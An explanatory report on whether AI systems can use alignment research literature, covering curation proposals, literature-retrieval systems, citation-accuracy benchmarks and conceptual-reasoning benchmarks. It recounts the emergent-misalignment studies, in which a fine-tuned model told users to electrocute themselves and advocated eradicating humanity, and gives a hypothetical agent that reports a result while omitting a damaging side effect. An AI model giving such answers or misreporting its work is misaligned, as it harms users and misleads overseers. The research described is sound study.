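# Testing whether AI systems can make productive use of alignment literature

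## What would count as productive use of alignment literature?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and the research on that problem. Some of the research is experimental, such as training a model to misbehave under controlled conditions and then looking for the cause inside it. Some is theoretical, such as work on what it would mean for a machine to have goals or for a person to correct them safely. The field overlaps with "AI safety", which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) defines as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Language models now do part of this work, and researchers have begun to test whether the models can do anything useful with the existing literature.

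### Where alignment research is recorded

Alignment researchers publish in an unusual mix of places, partly because they value speed. In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected the field's output and counted 707 papers on the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site. Another 1,326 items came from blogs and personal websites, and the rest from wikis, newsletters, transcripts, reports and books. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so anyone who searches only for papers will miss much of the theory.

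AI companies also publish research blogs and "system cards", long documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's system cards are about 60 pages long and, according to Arb Research, contain a large part of the company's public safety work. Researchers also share notes and drafts that never become public, which Arb's review leaves out.

Kirchner and colleagues called the lack of a coherent overview "a major bottleneck". They were thinking of human newcomers.

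### The curation proposal

People now make the same complaint with AI systems in mind as the readers. If AI systems will do much of the alignment research of the next few years, people could select, organise, annotate or rewrite the literature so that those systems can use it better. This is corpus curation, where the corpus is all alignment papers, reports, posts and notes.

Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that partial progress on theoretical projects that would take people decades is valuable even if powerful AI is only a few years away and no human ever completes the work. A half-finished research agenda can still serve as a prompt that directs a capable AI to the problem. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. How well anyone can steer an AI along a line of research depends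 on how well people already understand it.

Other versions of the proposal differ over what to write down. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* asks researchers to record how they work as well as what they conclude, through edit histories, screen recordings, meetings and spoken commentary, because years of thought can go into a ten-page paper that shows little of it. Shinkle, Jang and Thibodeau (2025), in *Automating AI safety*, propose a smaller step, which is to document the field's software in a form that agents can read (agents are language models that work in a loop with tools, for example to search, write code and run experiments). Their agents made small mistakes with popular programming packages but misunderstood the basic structure of niche ones built for safety research. Parkinson (2026), in *Writing science that humans and machines can read*, says that scientific publishing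 in general has not adapted to machine readers.

Curation helps at least a little if models do somewhat better with good documents than with bad ones, but that is well short of what would make it the *best* use of a researcher's time.

Somebody has to direct the AI systems to the material. In the comments on Vladimir_Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic argued that agents will take up a research direction only if the leaders of an AI company, or an AI they defer to, choose it. On that view, a neglected agenda could go unused even if it were well written up. The researcher John Wentworth replied that companies sell access to models close to their best, so outsiders can direct those models themselves. Lucas Teixeira doubted that this would be enough, since the companies could keep most of the computing power for their own projects.

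The literature must also be the bottleneck, meaning that improving it would raise the output of useful research more than improving any other single factor. The evidence that first suggested this is thin and old. Demski (2024), in *LLMs for Alignment Research*, found the models of the day helpful with programming but got "garbage" on mathematical and philosophical questions about alignment. Demski thought scarce training data might be the cause, but was unsure, and proposed a model that experts would correct and add to, rather like a shared wiki. More recently, Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reports that Anthropic named insufficient context as one of its remaining obstacles to automating work. That favours curation, though Africa sees the main limit as making vague concerns precise and deciding which directions matter.

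AI systems may also do the curating. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, the blogger Scott Alexander counts a good summary of the evidence on a topic as useful work "with a time limit", since models should be able to review the evidence equally well within a few years. Anthropic's model Claude has already done some of this work. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (Corm, 2026) describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers that Claude summarised and tagged, which one person built in about a month. It is compact enough for another AI to scan before choosing what to read in full. The database under-represents blog posts and other work outside arXiv. This is a real gap because much of the theory is in such work, but it comes from how Corm searched for papers and is probably easy to fix. Models cannot summarise knowledge that nobody has written down, so Alexander's objection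 applies more to reorganising published papers than to recording what researchers know and do.

Finally, the material has to be worth passing on. Another commenter on Vladimir_Nesov's post, Charbel-Raphaël, estimated that short timelines make long-horizon research perhaps ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on existing systems or on policy. If the theory is misguided, giving it to future AI systems could entrench the mistake.

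### From a disagreement to a list of tasks

In 2022 the research organisation Ought tried to identify specific alignment research tasks that AI could help with. The alignment researcher Jan Leike favoured automating alignment research with sufficiently aligned AI systems, and Paul Christiano considered good research from early AI about as important as doing the research oneself. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the plan close to a contradiction, because an AI able to do such research would already be dangerous. Ought suspected that people had different tasks in mind, and offered $200 to $2,000 for each well-specified one. A submission had to state who needed help and with what, describe the system's inputs and intended outputs, and give 2 to 20 worked examples.

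Ought's criterion for a task is that a system producing outputs roughly as good as the examples would substantially help the researcher in the situation described. This is a good definition of productive use. But help with many tasks may not speed up the field much. Ought supposed, for illustration, that alignment is 70% easy work that AI can do and 30% hard work that it cannot help with. Even if the easy part took no time, the whole would go only about 3.3 times faster (1 divided by 0.3).

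Ought's sample tasks included explaining why a paper adds a certain penalty to its training method, finding ways a proposal could fail, inventing a new proposal, and carrying out the first step of a research plan. These correspond to four uses of the literature, roughly from easiest to hardest: answering questions from it, judging it, extending it, and doing new research with it.

### Four uses of one paper

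One finding can illustrate all four. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on code with security holes that the prompts never asked for. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or in models trained on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational.

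*Answering questions* is the easiest use, but a system can quote a paper correctly and still answer badly. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures for how often the model misbehaved: 20% of answers on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 that the experimenters had fixed in advance. A system that replied only "20%" would omit the lower figure and the fact that the eight questions were selected.

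*Judging* the paper means saying how far its evidence supports its conclusions. Betley and colleagues had a second language model score each answer for alignment and coherence, and most later studies kept the method. Domingues and colleagues collect later criticisms of it. The measured rate of misalignment depends on the answer format, the scoring model and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned, and the method can mistake a loss of capability for misalignment. An attentive reader could have raised most of these points when the paper appeared. Other evidence is harder to weigh. When Nadaf trained a much smaller open model on the same two datasets, insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version 4.5 to 8.0%, so the contrast central to the original finding disappeared, or even reversed. A good judge has to decide whether this counts against the finding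 or only shows that the effect is weak in small models.

*Extending* the paper means working out what to ask next. One example is the question of why training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour so widely. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the internals of three versions of one model to test whether training on insecure code erodes the alignment a model already had. Nadaf contrasted two other explanations. The first is that the model treats bad code as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating, and then imitates that author everywhere. The second is that the broad change is a by-product of optimisation, because some of the changes that serve the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. These explanations predict different results when a fixed amount of bad data covers four topics instead of one. A test of extension should check whether an AI system can get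 from two loose explanations to an observation that could distinguish them.

*Carrying out* new research adds the work of turning an idea into a result that others can trust. Nadaf identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a reckless persona, and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. But the intervention also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, and an agent that reported the fall without mentioning this would have misled its readers. In a larger study, Domingues and colleagues used eight models, thirteen training datasets and 3,202 test items, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. They write that it is still unclear why the effects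 of narrow training spread, partly because each explanation rests on its own mix of models and data.

The order of difficulty is only rough. An agent may competently run an experiment that it would never have thought to choose. Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work ASAP*, similarly distinguished automating processes that people have designed, which looked feasible at the time, from automating research itself, which did not. Some kinds of work are also easier to grade than others. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is optimistic about evaluating experimental alignment work, since much of it resembles normal science, which humanity has a good record of checking. Conceptual work is harder to grade because often people can check it only by thinking about it.

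### What a test of curation has to vary

If a model scores 90% on questions about emergent misalignment, we learn almost nothing about the value of curation. The model may not have needed the literature, or it may have been able to use the disorganised version well enough. A score of 20% is no more informative, since the model may be too weak to use any document, however well written.

The result depends on at least four things: the model *M*, its tools *T* (including the prompts and program around it), the task *K* and the literature supplied *L*. Writing the score as *S*, the gain from curation is

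*S(M, T, K, L_curated) − S(M, T, K, L_raw)*.

The two terms being compared may differ only in the literature. The simplest version is an ablation, in which the experimenter removes the literature and measures how much performance drops. This shows whether the literature helps, but testing whether curation helps also requires a comparison with the raw literature. Shinkle and colleagues suggested this kind of design for software documentation, in which experimenters vary how heavily they compress and filter the documentation, then measure how well agents perform on relevant tasks.

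For emergent misalignment, one group of agents might receive the follow-up papers as published. Another would receive the same papers with a note warning that rates from different question sets are not comparable and listing the explanations still in dispute. Both would then design an experiment, and experts would grade the designs without knowing which group produced them. The people who write the note must not know the grading scheme. If the note recommends a check for lost capability and the graders award points for that check, the second group would gain points just by following the note.

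A positive gain would show that curation helps. To show that the literature is the *bottleneck*, one would also have to try a stronger model or better tools and find that the same amount of effort on those produces a smaller gain.

### Memorisation and cut-off dates

Most alignment literature is public, and language models train on public text, so memorisation (a model's recall of a text from its training data) can be mistaken for reasoning. A recent model asked what experiment should follow the 2025 paper may propose testing the persona explanation because it was trained on papers that did so. This inflates scores for judging and extending. In a test of curation, memorisation can instead shrink the measured benefit of supplying the literature, because agents that receive no documents have still memorised much of it. A null result on famous old papers is therefore weak evidence of what curation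 would do for new or obscure ones.

Ought anticipated part of the problem. Its task format had an "info constraints" field, which could set a date limit or name documents to keep out of both training and search. One sample task asked for new ideas on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned about events its users cannot see. The task allowed web data only up to 8 March 2022 and excluded the results of an earlier prize competition on the problem. A commenter who suggested having systems predict Yudkowsky's objections to a given approach wanted a similar restriction, because a system that can work out what he would say is more useful than one that looks up what he has said.

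Few experimenters can retrain a large model without a chosen set of documents, so they usually test on papers that appeared after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data end, and block web searches that would find them. Some of the papers' content still gets into the training data, because alignment researchers circulate drafts and notes well before a paper's official date. This method also limits experimenters to a few months of literature, which the next model's training data will probably include.

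## Can AI systems find alignment research and answer questions about it correctly?

A language model can answer a question about alignment research from memory, from passages a fixed program selects for it, or from documents it finds by searching. A better-curated library can help immediately in the last two cases, but it can help a model answering from memory only after its developers retrain it.

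### From a question to a cited answer

A model answering from memory relies on information stored in its parameters during training. That information doesn't include papers published after the training cut-off, and the model has no reliable record of where any of it came from. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o made up citations in 78 to 90% of cases when asked for recent literature in fields such as computer science and biomedicine.

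The usual remedy is retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and placing them in the model's input. To build OpenScholar, a retrieval system, Asai and colleagues split 45 million open-access papers into 250-word blocks and attached the paper's title to each block. A small model then turned each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a question comes in, the system embeds it in the same way, takes the 100 passages with the closest embeddings, and adds results from a keyword search and a web search.

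Embedding is fast but imprecise because the small model processes the question and the passages separately, so a second model reads the question alongside each candidate passage and scores its relevance. The system keeps the best five or ten passages, with no more than three from any one paper. The main language model uses these to draft an answer with citations. It then writes up to three criticisms of its draft, retrieves more passages if needed to address a criticism, revises the draft, and checks that each claim has support.

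Leaving out the self-criticism, Asai and colleagues write the process as

*y, C = G(x, R(x, D))*,

where *x* is the question, *D* the store of documents, *R* the retriever, *G* the model that writes, *y* the answer and *C* its citations. Curation changes *D*, so it helps only if *R* then delivers something better. Some retrievers would work against alignment literature in particular. OpenScholar's ranking gives extra weight to papers with many citations, which would push down forum posts, where much of the theory is. Splitting also carries a risk, since a claim can end up in one block and its qualification in the next.

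In *Introducing PaperQA3*, White, Braza and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Edison Scientific, gave its literature system fewer fixed steps. The earlier version, PaperQA2, worked through a constrained loop, while in PaperQA3 the model inspects documents, chooses when to look at a figure and decides when it has enough to answer. White and colleagues report accuracy gains of 15 to 45% over PaperQA2, but they also improved the underlying models and added the ability to read figures, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the extra freedom. Reading figures can matter a great deal. For example, the paper on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein structures, shows only in a figure panel that removing one celebrated component did little harm.

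Research agents can also compile a survey of the literature for themselves before they start, as four "librarian" agents did in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

### Datasets and chatbots for alignment

Kirchner and colleagues assembled their collection of alignment research to map the field. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), they grouped the texts into subfields by similarity and trained a classifier to find relevant articles that the collection had missed. They did not test whether a model could answer questions from the collection.

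Volunteers at the Stampy project, which runs the introductory site aisafety.info, soon took over the dataset and extended it as they tried to build a system that could find alignment research and answer questions about it. The project's page for the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* lists 14,271 documents, including forum posts, arXiv papers, newsletters and videos. The page includes a warning that posts from LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the field began, give too much weight to doom and existential risk. The warning is about training models on the dataset, but the same imbalance will also skew answers based on documents retrieved from it.

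Stampy's chatbot uses standard retrieval. It splits documents into fixed-size chunks, searches for those closest to the question, and prompts the model with instructions for citing them. It also offers answers at three levels of difficulty, defines jargon, and points users to answers written by people. Three students had built a predecessor on the 2022 data. They attached the author's name and the title to every passage, so that a search for one researcher's view of a topic would return that researcher's own writing even where the text never mentions the name. This form of corpus curation takes very little work, and its effect would have been easy to test by removing the labels.

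Neither team published such a test. The students saw a large improvement over plain ChatGPT, but they judged it by eye. One early user complained that the tool had trouble with basic AI safety questions, and the students agreed that it sometimes did. Stampy launched its chatbot as an early prototype that might be inaccurate and planned to collect user ratings. Neither team reported a fixed set of questions, an accuracy rate or a count of wrong citations, so these projects show only that people can build a chatbot for alignment literature.

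No later test of this kind seems to exist either. The closest is in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which has more than 4,000 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from alignment blogs, essays, podcasts and a textbook. Each question puts an AI in a high-stakes situation and offers it an aligned and a misaligned action. The answers show how a model is inclined to behave, but a model could choose the aligned action every time without knowing the arguments in any of the sources.

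### What retrieval adds in other sciences

Evidence on accuracy has to come from other fields. Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, a test that includes 100 computer science questions that each need several papers to answer. Experts listed what a good answer to each question should include. A language model then graded the answers, basing 60% of the score on the experts' lists and 40% on general qualities such as length, expertise and use of citations.

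GPT-4o scored 45.0 from memory, 52.4 with simple retrieval and 57.7 with the whole OpenScholar process. Taking retrieval away therefore cost 7 to 13 points out of 100, and some of that may come from the marks for citing sources. The effect on citations was much larger. Asai and colleagues measured *citation recall*, the share of statements needing support whose citations supply it, and *citation precision*, the share of citations that support their statement and are needed there. They combined the two as

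*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*.

On the same questions, GPT-4o's citation F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 0.1 from memory, 31.1 with simple retrieval and 39.5 with OpenScholar. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could therefore recall a fair amount of computer science but could hardly ever cite the correct sources from memory. Retrieval did not always improve the answers. On a set of detailed questions about single AI papers, GPT-4o's score fell from 21.2 to 18.3 with retrieval, although that score only measured overlap in wording with a reference answer.

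Sixteen scientists also compared OpenScholar's answers with answers by experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model. They preferred the answers of GPT-4o alone 32% of the time. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026) pointed out that the preferred answers were much longer than the human ones, which makes the result less impressive. *Nature* published the work in February 2026, but the models in it date from 2024, so the scores are out of date.

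### Finding one fact, and combining many

AI systems have quickly become better at finding single facts in papers. LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions from 2024, required systems to find a particular biology paper and read its full text, and allowed them to reply that they were unsure. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports that the first version of PaperQA got 36.7% of all the questions right and 76.5% of those it attempted, which implies that it declined about half. *Aviary* (2024) recounts that PaperQA2 matched human experts' accuracy on all the questions and exceeded their accuracy on attempted questions.

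Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, replaced that test with LitQA3, which has 168 questions and no multiple-choice options to guess from. Experts wrote nearly all the questions so that only one source would answer each. The best score on Edison Scientific's leaderboard, *LABBench2*, is 85.1%, by GPT-5.2 Pro with tools. In an independent rerun, Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, the ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 79.9%, close to the 81.5% Laurent and colleagues reported. The top entries are all models from around the start of 2026, so current models probably do better. White and colleagues caution that scores could also be too high, because people discuss benchmark questions online and an agent with web search may find the answer there instead of in the paper.

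Other parts of LABBench2 separate finding a document from reading it. Laurent and colleagues asked models about scientific figures after giving them the figure itself, the whole paper, or nothing, in which case the model had to find the paper first. GPT-5.2 scored highest in all three conditions, with 66.3% when given the figure, 64.4% when given the paper and 42.6% when given nothing. Its score therefore fell by about 2 points when it had to pick the right figure out of the paper, and by about 22 more when it also had to find the paper. For questions about tables, the best scores in the same three conditions were 95%, 88% and 70%. On questions about supplementary files, which come in many formats, the best model scored only 36.8%.

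This is the most useful result here for the curation proposal, because supplying the right document helped a strong model a good deal even though it had search tools. Biology papers may be an unusually hard case because the literature is enormous and much of the evidence is in images. Alignment has a few thousand papers and a large number of forum posts, most of them plain text on open web pages. An index of them might therefore give an agent less than the 22-point gain seen here.

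The leaderboard compares scores with and without tools only for the whole suite, so it doesn't show how much of LitQA3 a model can answer without search. Across the suite, GPT-5.2 averaged 34.5% without tools and 60.9% with them. The run with tools also used a higher reasoning setting, and the suite includes tasks such as manipulating DNA sequences, where tools help for reasons unrelated to literature.

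Scores drop when the answer is spread across several places. *AstaBench* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, tested 57 agents on a broad set of research tasks and found generally low overall scores. The best agent in *PaperArena* (2025) scored 38.78% on questions that required reasoning over papers with several tools, and 18.47% on the hard ones. Current agents may do better than these 2025 results.

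A stricter and more recent test uses Cochrane reviews, in which medical experts weigh all the studies on a treatment. Princeton's *SciConBench* turns the aims of more than 9,000 reviews into questions and breaks the experts' conclusions into small factual statements. Agents may search the web for the underlying studies, but the benchmark blocks the review and any page that reveals its conclusion. The scorer also breaks the agent's conclusion into statements and compares the two lists. Precision is the share of the agent's statements that the experts' conclusion supports, and recall is the share of the experts' statements that the agent reproduced.

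The best agent in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, a June 2026 preprint, had an F1 of 0.337 out of 1. The preprint gives 0.95 as a rough upper limit, but that came from scoring the reviewers' own conclusions. A second team of experts starting from the same studies would surely score lower, though nobody has measured by how much. More worryingly, a high proportion of the conclusions across models contradicted the expert review on at least one fact.

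A question such as "how strong is the evidence for the persona explanation of emergent misalignment?" is much closer to this test than to LitQA3. If the results carry over to alignment research, current systems can usually find what a given paper reported but are much less reliable at working out what a dozen papers establish together.

### Citations that do not support the claim

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that do not exist from citations to real sources that do not support the sentence. Search has made nonexistent sources much rarer, and sources that do not support the sentence are now the larger problem.

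In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on 130 research questions, then fetched every page the reports cited. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77% of the time, depending on the model, so a working link to a relevant page is very weak evidence that the claim is true.

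When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload. If they are right, a small, well-chosen set of documents could work better than a long search, but they varied only the amount of searching and did not test a curated set. Their scoring may also exaggerate the problem, because it assigns a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including any that the cited page was not meant to support.

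Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites one test in which 78 to 94% of citations held up and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These results vary too much for a single rate to describe how often AI citations are wrong, so a rate for alignment literature would have to be measured on that literature.

Such an error could arise with the paper by Kirchner and colleagues. Suppose someone asks whether alignment research on arXiv is in decline, and a system replies, "Yes. Kirchner and colleagues found that publications on arXiv have decreased in recent years." The link leads to the real paper, and the data Kirchner and colleagues first collected did show a decrease. But they found that the decrease came from a fault in how they had collected the articles, corrected it, and reported in their abstract that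 the field is growing quickly. A system could easily make this mistake if its retriever returned the passage about the decrease without the explanation.

| Check | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Does the link work? | No. The paper exists. |
| Is the source on the topic? | No. It is about exactly this topic. |
| Citation precision and recall, judged on the retrieved passage | Not if the passage ends before the correction. |
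| Fact check against the full source | Yes, if the judge reads as far as the correction. |
| Experts' list of required ingredients | Yes, if the list includes the faulty data. |
| Statement-by-statement comparison with an expert conclusion | Yes. The expert conclusion says the field is growing. |

The dependable checks in the table need an expert who already knows the right answer, and alignment lacks a set of questions with expert answers. Scientists spent an average of 56 minutes writing each question and full answer with citations for ScholarQABench, so writing 100 for alignment would take only about 93 hours. Some questions should cover findings that later work corrected or disputed, because an answer about these can be wrong even when every citation in it looks sound.

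## Can they tell a good argument about alignment from a bad one?

To say what a dozen alignment papers establish together, a model has to weigh their arguments, and often no experiment or proof can show whether it has weighed them well. One example is the claim that a model that behaves well in every test will still behave well once it is far more capable than its testers. We have no earlier case to compare this with, and building such a system to find out could be dangerous.

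*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls questions of this sort conceptual. Nobody has access to the right answer and there is no widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, while whether a chemical causes cancer is not, even if it is hard to find out. Much theoretical work on alignment mixes conceptual questions with other kinds. For example, a researcher might define mathematically what it means for an AI to accept correction and then prove a theorem about the definition. Anyone with the training can check the proof, but whether the definition captures what people mean by accepting correction is a conceptual question.

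Cooper and colleagues work around the lack of known answers by rating arguments instead of conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, and Bob objects that it fails when the amounts of well-being are infinite. If Alice has already limited her proposal to finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and both supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can see that. Few of the big debates in philosophy have been settled, but the two sides often agree on which arguments matter. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is limited, because anyone rating a critique that simply denies a disputed premise has to take a side on that premise.

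### The LMCA dataset

The group works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The group's main dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), contains 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues. The position texts range from single claims to long essays, on topics including AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics.

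The paper on the dataset describes an earlier release with 442 positions and 951 critiques, the group's term for arguments against a position. Of the positions, 168 came from books and another 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated many, had their best automated judges rate them all, and picked by hand from those the judges disagreed on. They also added some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly.

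Raters do not see where a critique came from, though they can often tell when a language model wrote it. They score it from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

| Criterion | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? |
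| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it argues? |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does it keep to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength. A critique with 0.5 on each refutes a quarter of the position, so a reader who had been fully convinced should now be 75% confident. The rater then adjusts for insight, clarity and errors. In an example from the rubric, the position is that perfect memory makes AI agents *potentially* very dangerous, and a critic replies by describing a harmless agent that remembers a great deal. This strongly refutes the claim that memory always makes an agent dangerous, but that isn't the position, so centrality is very low and the critique scores badly.

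Some of the other rules would suit reviewers of alignment research. Appeals to authority don't count toward a critique's strength, and neither do complaints that a position fails to justify its claims, unless the critic says which claims and what is wrong with them. If a position proposes an alignment technique with a loophole, a critique that points out the loophole should score highly even if the loophole is easy to close.

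One of the published examples shows how a model can go wrong. The position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

- One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This fails because the premise only states what somebody believes, and three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the argument only works if the second premise means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is itself a moral claim. The experts gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the weak critique 0.9 and praised its precision. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly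 typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong verdict without thinking very much.

### How far the experts agree

Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so it matters whether others would have rated them similarly. Caspar Oesterheld also rated 209 critiques in the earlier release, and the two differed by 0.139 on a weighted average of the criteria. GPT-5, the best model in that round, differed from Cooper by 0.208.

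The group also ran a more thorough check on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated part of the set. They then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their disagreements, with instructions to change a score only in response to a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each rater's scores differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13. Afterwards they differed by 0.06 to 0.07, while GPT-5's differed by 0.17. The comparison slightly favors the humans, since their own scores make up the average.

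Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text, and only three remained after the meetings. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is good evidence for the idea behind the dataset, though it comes from a few people who work closely together.

### Turning agreement into a score

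The research group Epoch AI describes how the current LMCA score works. It is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. If *xᵢ* is the experts' rating of critique *i*, *yᵢ* is the model's, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages across all critiques, the correlation is

*r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]*.

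It equals 1 when the model's ratings rise in exact proportion to the experts', and is around 0 when there is no linear relation between them. Here are two invented judges rating five invented critiques:

| Critique | Experts | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **Average error** | | **0.30** | **0.18** |
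| **Correlation × 100** | | **98** | **48** |

For Judge A, the top of the fraction is 0.290 and the bottom is √(0.66 × 0.132), or about 0.295, which gives 0.98. For Judge B, the top is 0.300 and the bottom is √(0.66 × 0.588), or about 0.623, which gives 0.48. Judge B matches the experts exactly on four of the five critiques but rates a worthless one far too high. Judge A rates almost every critique too high, but still scores 0.98 because it separates the good critiques from the bad.

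This is a sensible choice if people want a judge to sort arguments for them. The obvious alternative, measuring how far a model's ratings are from the experts', can reward models that understand very little. Cooper and colleagues found that, on the earlier release, only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a "judge" that gave every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3.

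The experts' ratings contain some noise, so even an ideal judge would not reach 100. The group estimates a ceiling of about 85, based on the agreement between raters.

LMCA can also test arguments that models write. If a position already has three rated critiques, the researchers ask one model to write a fourth. They then give a second model the rubric and the three critiques with their ratings, and ask it to rate the new one. Cooper and colleagues say the resulting ratings are fairly accurate, but they do not yet count this test towards their published index.

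### Consistency and decision theory

The group built two smaller benchmarks to go with LMCA. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences fit together. Separate copies of the model answer related questions, so that no copy can adjust its answer to match another's. For any claims A and B, the probability of A must be at least as high as the probability that A and B are both true:

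*P(A) ≥ P(A and B)*.

Suppose one copy puts the chance that a certain training method produces a deceptive model at 20%. Another puts the chance that it produces a deceptive model *and* that inspection of the model's internals reveals this at 30%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, so at least one answer is wrong, whatever the true probabilities are. ACCoRD has nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types. Models wrote them, and the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved.

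A model that gives inconsistent answers is unreliable on those questions, but consistency is weak evidence of good judgement. A model that answered 50% to both questions would be consistent while knowing nothing about either.

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) covers only situations in which an agent's choice is informative about what similar agents will do. In the best-known case, Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that contains a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. Such puzzles could become practical for AI systems, which may have to deal with exact copies of themselves. The benchmark has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers. Oesterheld wrote nearly all of them, and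 Cooper checked them all. According to Epoch AI, guessing at random would get 40% of them right. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box, and do not count towards the score.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) combines the three benchmarks, rescaled so that 0 corresponds to random guessing:

*CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench*.

With a ceiling of 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, the best possible index score is 0.6 × 85 + 20 + 20 = 91.

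### Scores in August 2026

When Cooper and colleagues announced the index on 12 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (margin of error 2.1). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, did better than Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but not on this one, although it answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. Models released since August have probably scored higher, and current figures are on the index's website.

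DTBench therefore has little room left to show improvement, and most of the remaining room is in LMCA and ACCoRD. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA to reach a combined 73.6, even if it got perfect marks on the two smaller benchmarks, so it was already a fairly good judge of these arguments. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate about a year after the announcement.

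This rise came with better models, without anyone reorganising the alignment literature, and the earlier release showed the same pattern. In the 2025 tests, a company's newer and larger models usually judged critiques better than its older and smaller ones, while the weakest models did no better than chance. Turning on "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this mode mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the benefit does not carry over to judging critiques.

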